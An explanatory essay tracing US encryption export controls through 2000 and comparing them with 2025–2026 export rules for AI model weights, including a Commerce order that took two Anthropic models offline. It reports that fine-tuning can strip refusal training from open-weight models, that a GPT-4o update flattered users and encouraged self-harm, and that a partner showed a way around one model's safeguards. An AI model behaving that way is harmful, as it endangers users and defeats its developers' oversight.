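# The end of US encryption export controls and what it implies for open-weight AI models

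## Encryption, model weights and export licenses: the basics

Through the 1990s, US export controls required a government license to send most strong encryption software abroad. The government largely dropped these controls in 2000. People who want AI developers to remain free to publish their models now cite that decision as a precedent. They argue that controls on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would fail because the technology would spread anyway, and would be unlawful because the First Amendment protects the publication of code.

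Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, argues in *America Should Out-Open China* (2026) that controls would fail. It describes open-weight AI as "the lesson of the first Crypto War all over again." Strong encryption already existed in the 1990s and was going to keep spreading, so rules that weakened it would have affected only the people who obeyed them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in court, makes a legal argument. It said in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. Both texts make a slightly narrower case than the one people cite them for. Coin Center's example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 design that gave the government a copy of every user's key, and the dispute over it was separate from the one over exports. EFF was writing about models that stay on a company's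 servers, and it allows that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited regulation.

Whether the end of US encryption export controls is a precedent for open-weight AI models depends on details of cryptography, machine learning and trade law.

### Encryption, keys and code

Encryption transforms a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A toy version moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places. With a shift of three, MEET becomes PHHW. The method, or algorithm, is to move each letter forward, and the key is the number three. A recipient who knows the key moves the letters back. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try all 25 possible shifts with a pencil in a few minutes.

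Modern software uses keys made of bits (zeros and ones), and the key length is the number of bits. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. The same machine would need roughly 10²² years for a 128-bit key. A long key doesn't make up for a weak algorithm, but if the algorithm is sound, key length is a fair measure of strength, and the government could use it to set a limit. Netscape, which made an early web browser, eventually released one version with 40-bit encryption and another with 128-bit, according to a book from the technical publisher Packt.

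Programs, including encryption programs, exist in two forms. Source code is the program as people write and read it, in a language such as C. If the letters are numbered 0 to 25, the toy cipher above comes down to one line of it:

`c = (m + k) % 26`

Here *m* is the number of the original letter, *k* is the key, *c* is the number of the encrypted letter, and `% 26` wraps Z around to A. The line is source code, the form that people can read. A programmer can learn the method from it, but a processor can't run it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the binary instructions that the computer executes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described source code and object code as representing the same instructions. Export law treats them differently in places, and the encryption lawsuits centered on source code.

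### What model weights are

A developer creates an AI model by choosing an architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations the model will perform, and training it on data, rather than by writing out its abilities line by line. Training sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) describes the weights and architecture together as the entire working model. A person can learn very little by reading the numbers in a weights file. In that respect the file is more like object code than source code, though no compiler produced it and no readable original exists.

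Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. American frontier laboratories have traditionally hosted their models, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights and users run the model on machines they own or rent. Under the definitions in Brookings's *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), an open-weight developer discloses only the weights, while a strictly open-source developer also discloses information about the training data and the code that produced the weights.

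The most obvious difference between open-weight and hosted models is who controls the copies. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can pass it on. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not the model itself, although a determined customer can collect many answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

Users of an open-weight model can also change it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this defeats the usual safeguards. Developers often surround a model with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can leave the filters off. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but users can reverse that with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned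 for this purpose already exist. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process onerous. Some developers of hosted models sell fine-tuning too, but the altered model stays on their servers, where they can monitor its use and shut it off.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down the original posting makes a model harder to find, but existing copies keep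 working. Advocates of open weights acknowledge this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Governments can shut off hosted AI models more easily than open-weight ones. Two hosted models from Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, went offline worldwide for 18 days after a Commerce Department order in June 2026, as R Street, a free-market think tank, recounts in *Model Panic*. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released the day after the order, runs on its users' own machines and can't be shut off centrally.

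### How an export license works

An export license is a government document that permits a specific export transaction. About 95 percent of exported items require no license, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. Two sets of rules matter for encryption and AI. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover munitions and, until 1996, covered encryption. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

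Under the EAR, an exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, a catalog of sensitive items. Each entry has a classification number (5D002 for encryption software) and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or nuclear nonproliferation. The exporter then checks a country chart to see whether those reasons trigger a license requirement for the destination. Many listed items need a license for only a few countries. Encryption was an extreme case, since in 2000 the general rule still required a license for every destination except Canada. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no license, unless a separate restriction applies to the buyer, use or destination.

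An exporter may be able to use a license exception even when the list and the chart require a license. BIS's *§ 740.1 Introduction* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise need a license. The item remains subject to the EAR. An exporter who breaks the conditions loses the exception, and BIS can change the conditions later.

An export can also take place without anything crossing a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Trade lawyers call this a deemed export. If a Boston laboratory gives a visiting Indian engineer controlled source code for a machine tool, it has, for licensing purposes, exported the code to India. According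 to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule does not apply to recipients who are US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a status the government grants to some others. It also does not apply to object code, so the laboratory could give the engineer the compiled version of the same program without making a deemed export.

Unlike a license exception, the published exclusion takes an item out of the EAR altogether. The current wording is in *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This can be through an open library, a trade show, a subscription that anyone can buy, or a public website. A company that posts ordinary software publicly therefore needs no license, no matter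 who downloads it.

### When posting a file is an export

The EAR definition of an export covers transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes a download from a US server to a computer abroad. This hardly matters for ordinary software, because posting it publicly also brings it within the exclusion for published software. Posting is a legal problem only for software that the exclusion doesn't cover.

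Encryption software classified under 5D002 stays within the EAR even after publication, unless its source code is public too. If that code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, its publisher must also notify the government. Until 2021, this requirement applied to standard cryptography as well. Encryption also has its own definition of an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, making software that remains under the EAR available on a website that people outside the United States can reach is an export unless the poster takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers. For certain encryption products, those precautions include checking the internet addresses of foreign requesters for signs of a government user, warning recipients that export rules apply, and requiring them to acknowledge the warning.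 A site that does all this restricts who may receive the file and what they may do with it, so it is no longer publishing in the ordinary sense.

In 1997, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. He asked the Commerce Department how it classified them under an older version of this rule. Officials put four of his five programs under 5D002. They also told him that he could send the printed first chapter of his textbook abroad without a license, encryption code included, but that he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the same software. The text was identical, but a computer could use the electronic copy directly, while a reader of the book would have to type or scan the code first.

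The published exclusion has one other carve-out of this kind, for files posted online that are ready to use in a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm. By the same reasoning, these files remain controlled because they can produce a gun with little further effort, while an explanation of how a gun works may circulate. Neither carve-out mentions AI models.

### Files, products and services

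Arguments about "controlling encryption" or "controlling AI" often treat as one three activities that a government can control to very different degrees. One is publishing a file, as Junger wanted to do. Someone who does this has no customers and keeps no list of recipients. A license requirement can prevent the first posting if the author obeys it, but once the file is posted, the government can regulate only the people who hold copies.

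Much of the fight over encryption in the 1990s was about products that companies sold. A company that sells a product has contracts, invoices and foreign buyers, and it can ship a weaker version to some of those buyers. Many American companies either exported weakened versions of their software or stayed out of foreign markets, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015) by New America, a Washington think tank.

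The provider of a service keeps the technology and hands over only results. It can stop serving a customer at any time, which in practice gives the government its strongest means of control. The legal basis for that control is weaker, because BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and a user who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives an answer but not the weights. The June 2026 order raised the question of whether that exchange can be an export at all, and Harvard Law Review considers the government's probable theory a big stretch.

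These labels describe activities, and the same software can be involved in several. Netscape's browser was a commercial product, but the company also offered it as a free download, which made it impossible to keep the 128-bit version inside the United States. Similarly, a developer can post a model's weights as a file while other companies sell access to that model as a service. A precedent about one activity may have little bearing on another, and open-weight advocates are mainly defending the publication of files.

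Accounts of why the government relaxed encryption export controls in 2000 usually credit some mix of three pressures. First, strong encryption was available from foreign suppliers that American law did not reach. Second, American companies stood to lose sales, by some projections worth billions of dollars, and complained to the administration and Congress. New America stresses both of these pressures, along with campaigning by privacy groups. The third was First Amendment litigation by people who wanted to publish encryption code. EFF represented one of them, Daniel Bernstein, and says in a passage quoted by Lawfare that his case "changed United States export regulations on encryption software".

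## How the United States controlled encryption and what it gave up in 2000

All three pressures affected rules that the government revised almost every year in the 1990s. Until 1983 an American company needed an individual State Department license for every export of cryptography. By January 2000 it could sell encryption of any key length to almost any private buyer in the world after a single government review. The license requirement remains, but the government has narrowed it by adding exceptions, some of which still carry conditions.

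### Encryption as a munition

The ITAR put encryption on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalog of military goods. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a body that advises the government on science, describes this system in its last year. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, knowing that intelligence agencies would eventually lose access to foreign communications. They also wanted to see and influence what American companies were building. Any company that hoped to export had to show the government its product and explain how it worked.

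The State Department licensed exports case by case. A company applied to send a particular product to a particular foreign recipient for stated uses, and it had to write those limits into the sales contract. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on how sensitive the product was and who would use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*. The department had no deadline for deciding and could refuse a license on grounds as general as the national interest. Courts could not review its decisions.

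Goods on the Commerce Control List were easier to export. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only for specific reasons, and had to consider whether foreign suppliers offered an equivalent product. It usually reviewed a product once, after which the company could keep selling it abroad. Exporters therefore tried to persuade the State Department to transfer jurisdiction over their products to Commerce.

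In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, reached an agreement with the government that made this transfer automatic for some mass-market software. The product had to use RC2 or RC4, two algorithms from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. It could not let users alter the encryption or run the same data through both algorithms. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor a sample text and a key, then compared the vendor's encrypted result with the correct one. The department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than the Federal Register, so it could change them without public comment. The transfer normally covered only object code, and source code, which is easier to modify, stayed on the munitions list.

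The government allowed exports of stronger encryption for some purposes. Banks could buy products of any strength for money transactions, and by unwritten practice the State Department usually approved sales to foreign offices that American firms controlled. The National Research Council heard of a break-in at a multinational company's support offices in China, where the intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the State Department's practice did not easily cover it.

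The controls also affected products that had little to do with secrecy. The State Department and the NSA claimed authority over software that contained no encryption if it was designed to let users add it. Kerberos, a program that verifies the identity of people on a network, could also encrypt their messages. Most sites that offered Kerberos removed all of its cryptographic source code to avoid legal trouble, even though products that only verified identity were exempt.

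None of this applied inside the United States, where anyone could make, sell, import or use encryption of any strength. The limits still affected American customers because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, also from 2001, the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what was sold at home.

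### Why key length was the lever

Officials wanted foreigners to have encryption strong enough for commerce but weak enough for an intelligence agency to break. Key length let them set the strength in advance and adjust it in small steps. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could easily break anything it allowed out of the country. The council pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will distrust any limit the government could agree to.

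The time needed to find a key by trying every possibility depends heavily on the key's length. In 1998 EFF built a machine, the DES Cracker, to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm that the government had adopted in 1977. EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second over the whole search. Rambus, which later bought one of the firms that designed it, gives more than 92 billion at the moment the machine found the key. At about 90 billion keys a second, trying every *n*-bit key takes 2ⁿ / (9 × 10¹⁰) seconds.

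| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

An attacker who tries every key will on average find the right one halfway through. More money helps a great deal at 56 or 64 bits, since ten machines finish in a tenth of the time, but not at 128 bits, where even a million machines would need about 10¹⁴ years. If the algorithm was sound and the user kept the key safe, an intelligence agency with enough money could break 56-bit encryption but not 128-bit encryption.

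Researchers and volunteers tested the lower limits in public. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to break a 40-bit message in eight days. The message was a dummy order to Netscape's online shop, protected by the exportable version of Netscape's encryption. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service, someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

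Codebreakers first publicly broke DES in 1997. In early 1998 another attempt took 40 days and 50,000 processors linked over the internet, and searched about 85 percent of the possible keys, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES*. That July, EFF's machine needed only 56 hours, partly because it happened to find the right key after trying about a quarter of them. The project cost less than $250,000, mostly for research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. In January 1999 the same machine and nearly 100,000 ordinary PCs together found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, testing 245 billion keys a second (EFF 1999). Nobody by then had publicly broken a 128-bit key by brute force.

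Each of these efforts recovered the key to a single message. At 56 hours per key, a machine is too slow to monitor a network, and the public contests gave no evidence of what the NSA could do. But the 1998 result showed that a 56-bit key would not protect a secret worth $250,000 to someone else.

### From the Clipper chip to key recovery

The government could preserve its access to encrypted messages by limiting keys to a short length, or by allowing long keys and keeping a copy. The Clinton administration tried the second approach in April 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. The Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would each hold part of the key to every chip, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. In 1994 the administration made the system a federal standard for sensitive but unclassified calls and hoped that private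 companies would adopt it too. The companies objected strongly, particularly to government agencies holding the keys.

The administration then tried to make the idea more acceptable. In July 1994 it agreed to work on a voluntary system in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. By 1996 it was willing to let some organizations hold their own keys. It also renamed the arrangement from "key escrow" to "key recovery", which drew attention to its use for customers who had lost a key. Opponents called the successive plans Clipper II and Clipper III.

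Companies did have some use for key recovery, because a business that loses the key to its encrypted files loses the files. Many participants in the debate therefore expected a market for recovering stored data, but much less demand for recovering phone calls and email, which investigators also wanted to access. In a 1998 report, a group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned that every recovery system opens a new path for unauthorized access, and that building one on the scale law enforcement wanted would be costly and make systems less secure.

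The disputes over Clipper and exports merged in August 1995, when the administration offered to ease exports of 64-bit encryption software if an approved party held the keys. From then on, the administration used export permission to promote key recovery.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Bill Clinton ordered encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Control List, except for encryption designed for military use. The change took effect on December 30 through the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) and a matching Commerce Department rule.

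Exporters had wanted this transfer for years, but it came without some of the advantages they associated with Commerce. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), issued as Executive Order 13026, suspended the provisions on foreign availability. Clinton had determined that encryption exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that the government could not argue the point in public without exposing classified information. The commerce secretary could consider foreign products but did not have to, so an American company gained no right to a license by proving that a foreign competitor sold the same thing. The order also gave the Justice Department, home of the FBI, a vote on encryption licenses.

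In another clause, Clinton directed officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might convey. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum he signed the same day, applied this to source code, which officials were to treat as a product rather than as technical data because a computer can "easily and mechanically" turn it into object code. The memorandum also introduced the rule that treats posting encryption code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger both challenged these rules in court.

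The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), which later became BIS, was in charge. In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), BXA distinguished printed code from electronic code, a distinction Junger encountered the following year. BXA also reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

*Encryption Items* (1998), a rule the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) issued that September, includes complaints from some exporters who preferred the State Department's licensing process. They said that more agencies now reviewed each application and that approval took longer. A company with a license for thirty countries had to submit an entire new application to add another, whereas the State Department had accepted a letter. BXA agreed to accept letters for its broader licensing arrangements and promised to look for other ways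 to speed up the process.

### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

Under the December 1996 rule, the export requirements for a product depended on its key length and on whether the government could get the key. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys needed one review, which could take as little as seven days. Products with key recovery could have keys of any length if BXA approved whoever would hold the spare keys. These products had to allow officials with legal authority to read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user".

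From January 1997 to the end of 1998, companies could export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery if they submitted a business and marketing plan showing how they would develop or sell products with key recovery. Each permission lasted six months, and BXA renewed it only if the company had met the milestones in its plan. The arrangement was meant to give companies two years to build recovery products and a worldwide system of key holders. Products with encryption stronger than 56 bits and no key recovery generally still needed a license.

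Some companies went along with this, and in 1996 a group of them formed the Key Recovery Alliance to work on the obstacles. But the plan also needed support from other governments, and too few gave it. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, issued guidelines in 1997 that neither endorsed nor rejected government access to keys. The European Commission had strong reservations. Within the United States, FBI director Louis Freeh told the Senate in September 1997 that he wanted key recovery in all encryption products made in or imported into the country. Vice President Al Gore later said that this was the FBI's view and not a change in policy. In 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley defended the policy but called its implementation a failure.

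In September 1998 Gore announced that exporters of 56-bit products would no longer need a key-recovery plan. After one review, they could sell to customers anywhere except the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. EFF, a small nonprofit, had already shown two months earlier that it could break a 56-bit key.

The administration made exceptions for stronger encryption one industry at a time. In May 1997 it said it would allow banks to give customers home-banking software with keys of any length. The September 1998 rule let companies sell general-purpose encryption of any strength to banks in 45 countries. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a report to Congress, the rule covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70 percent of its financial institutions. Customers could use the products to communicate with their bank but not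 with each other.

The Bureau of Export Administration's second rule titled *Encryption Items* (1998) followed on December 31. It eased exports to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, medical organizations and online merchants. The Commerce Department counted 46 eligible countries for the last three groups. The bureau now had to define banks, health users and online merchants, and keep lists of countries. Hospitals in listed countries could buy 128-bit products under an exception that did not cover their patients.

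Outright refusals were rare by fiscal 1998. Companies filed 1,753 license applications for encryption that year. BXA approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, denied 13, worth about $2 million, and returned the other 165, worth about $378 million, without acting on them. These figures understate the effect of the controls, because companies designed their products around the rules. One company told the National Research Council that it had expected export hurdles and so removed all the cryptography from a product, including features that the government would probably have let through.

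### The 1999 announcement and the 2000 rule

On September 16, 1999, the administration announced that it would replace most of this system. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) describes a policy that would drop the lists of favored industries and countries and rely on a review before sale, reports after export, and continued scrutiny of sales to foreign governments. The same day, Clinton proposed a bill to protect law enforcement's access to keys held by third parties and to give the FBI's technical center $80 million over four years, but nobody introduced it in that Congress.

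The Bureau of Export Administration planned to issue the rule by December 15, but companies and privacy groups criticized its draft. On January 14, 2000, it published a revised version, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (65 Fed. Reg. 2492), which went further than the September announcement in several places.

**Key length.** Since 1992, key length had decided most cases. Companies could now export encryption products with keys of any length, without a license, to individuals, businesses and other private buyers. They did this under License Exception ENC, the section of the EAR that sets conditions for exporting encryption. A company could also lengthen the keys in a product that BXA had already reviewed if an executive first certified in writing that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

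A company still had to submit most new products to the government for a technical review before exporting them. It described the algorithms, the key lengths and the measures that kept users from modifying the encryption, and sent one copy of the request to BXA and another to Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. If it heard nothing for 30 days after BXA received a complete request, it could start selling to private buyers. BXA said the review was meant to classify products, not to delay or deny sales, but it could suspend the 30-day permission. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could receive encryption for internal use without review.

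**Retail products.** If BXA classified a product as retail, the company could sell it to foreign governments as well as private buyers. To qualify, a product had to be generally available, such as through shops, by mail order or as a download. It also had to work without substantial support from the seller and have encryption that users could not easily change. Versions customized for one client did not qualify, nor did high-end routers and other equipment for running large networks. Ordinary operating systems, small-office routers and free downloads could qualify. The definition in the September announcement was narrower, covering only products sold by independent shops and those designed for individual consumers.

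Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still required a license. A foreign ministry could buy an off-the-shelf program with 128-bit encryption under the exception, but not a high-end encrypting router. BXA's definition of a government included state research institutions and state companies that made weapons, but excluded most banks, utilities, schools and civilian hospitals. BXA said it might look favorably on license applications for civil purposes such as pensions and tax collection. Internet and telephone companies could use any product to serve the public, but needed a license to use a non-retail product for a service specific to a government.

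**Reporting.** The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999), a fact sheet released with the September announcement, called for reports on every export above 64 bits to a non-US entity. The final rule exempted retail sales to individual consumers, free or anonymous downloads, and products designed only for finance. For most other exports, companies had to report twice a year what they had shipped and to whom.

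The license exceptions did not cover Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. American companies could now share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a license, unless those employees were nationals of those countries.

**Public source code.** Anyone could post encryption source code on the internet without a review or a license. They had to send BXA the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it, and could do so by email. Knowingly sending the code to one of the seven countries remained illegal, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there. Authors who charged royalties on products built from their public code got similar treatment under License Exception ENC.

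The clause on public source code is the part of the 2000 rule closest to what open-weight developers want. BXA added it after criticism from companies and privacy groups; it was not in the September announcement or BXA's earlier draft. The clause covered only source code. A compiled program that its author gave away could qualify as retail, but BXA still had to review it first. Model weights are closer to a compiled program, so a developer who wants to post them gets less help from the January 2000 rule than Junger did.

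The government largely gave up on delaying the spread of strong encryption to private users, but it kept much of its ability to see what companies were building and where they sold it. The National Research Council had identified both as aims of the controls.

### What remained controlled

Encryption stayed on the Commerce Control List, and exporting it still required a license unless an exception applied. The exceptions did not cover the seven countries or non-retail sales to governments. Exporters also needed a license for products that let customers add their own encryption, unless the products were going to an American company's subsidiary. They needed one to transfer unpublished encryption technology to an American company's foreign partners as well. Military encryption remained on the munitions list. BXA repeated Clinton's reasoning that it controlled encryption software because of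 its function rather than what it expressed.

Most later changes loosened the procedure further. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. The Commerce Department's *2003 Foreign Policy Report* still justified the remaining controls on the grounds that people abroad could use encryption to harm American security and law enforcement. In 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* let companies export less sensitive products after registering with the government, without waiting for a review, but required them to file a yearly list of the products they had classified themselves.

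In March 2021 BIS stopped requiring exporters to give notice of public source code that uses standard cryptography, and to file a yearly list for many mass-market products. Public source code, which had only a license exception in 2000, now falls outside the EAR. Companies still export commercial encryption software under License Exception ENC. They can classify many products themselves, but must submit more sensitive ones to BIS and wait 30 days before exporting them. Some sales to foreign governments still need a license.

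The government made all of these changes by regulation. In 2001 the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center were still asking Congress to pass a law protecting the new freedom to export, because a later administration could reverse the rules. Congress had considered several bills to loosen the controls but had passed none.

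## How US export law has treated AI models since 2025

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added AI model weights to the Commerce Control List, which has included encryption software since 1996. The new license requirement exempted published weights from the start. Seventeen months later the department ordered one company to get a license before letting foreigners use two of its hosted models. No export rule had clearly covered that kind of use before.

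### Control number 4E091

A week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the January change in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule limited exports of the advanced chips used to train models. The rest created a new list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights are unpublished.

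BIS focused on weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their architectures, and competitors can work out many of the unpublished ones. But a model's output is meaningless without trained weights, and producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS also gave as a reason that stolen weights are easy to copy and their safeguards are easy to remove.

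The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in a little under four months. Officials had used key length in much the same way in the 1990s, as a number that a company knows in advance and a regulator can write into a rule. Key length was a better measure for encryption than compute is for AI, because two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" but acknowledged that private algorithmic advances let some developers get more out of the same resources.

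Exporting controlled weights required a license for every destination, and BIS would presume denial of applications except those for the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. But a license exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country keep weights in data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on chips made with American technology.

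Two limits on the rule matter for what happened in 2026. BIS classed weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign engineer in California would ordinarily have been a deemed export. However, BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country. It also placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. BIS aimed to control where the weights were stored while letting people around the world use the models.

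### Why the rule left published weights alone

The entry excluded the weights of any model that met the EAR's existing definition of "published". BIS explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It added that independent researchers used open weights to study safety and build defenses against cyberattacks, and that small companies used them for products such as translation software. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

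BIS also considered foreign availability when it decided in 2025 where the controls should begin. It thought controlling weights below the threshold would be ineffective because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. By contrast, Clinton had set foreign availability aside for encryption in 1996.

It even built the idea into the threshold. A closed model was exempt if it took less compute than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. If *C* is the compute used for a closed model and *P* is the compute needed to match the best published model, the entry applied only when

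*C* ≥ max(10²⁶, *P*)

If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice the nominal threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. The exemption applied wherever the open model came from, so a strong Chinese release could have loosened the controls on American closed weights.

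The entry also excluded fine-tuned versions of published models if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of *P* if that was higher.

In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden White House promised that the rule "does not in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The rule itself was more guarded. It cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. BIS likewise said it would keep watching the risks, and it never conceded that it lacked the power to control published weights.

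### A rescission without a removal

The rule's main compliance duties would have begun on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

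At least part of the rule's text was still in the regulations more than a year after the announcement, although many later accounts describe the rule as gone. On August 7, 2026, the section *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the online Code of Federal Regulations still authorized certain exports of weights "specified by ECCN 4E091" (an ECCN is an export control classification number). The section listed no amendments after January 2025. BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, so exporters faced little risk, but a non-enforcement policy is easier to reverse than a repeal.

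### The order of June 12, 2026

For the next year, export law affected AI mainly through chips. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show the government certain advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the review as voluntary, lasting up to 30 days and focused on cyber capabilities. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

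Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop it from performing cybersecurity tasks. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

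This was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from BIS telling one company that it now needs a license for something. BIS had sent such letters to chipmakers about sales to China. They take effect at once, without public comment, and usually concern particular customers or destinations. This one covered every foreigner worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. BIS had specifically exempted such employees from its 2025 license requirement for weights.

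Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a source quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the letter did not apply. The encryption controls had similarly affected the US market.

The two sides disagreed about what had led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which law professor Alan Rozenshtein published three days later, sets out both accounts. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort when the company refused.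 Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Fortune's source added that nobody had told the company of a national security threat beforehand.

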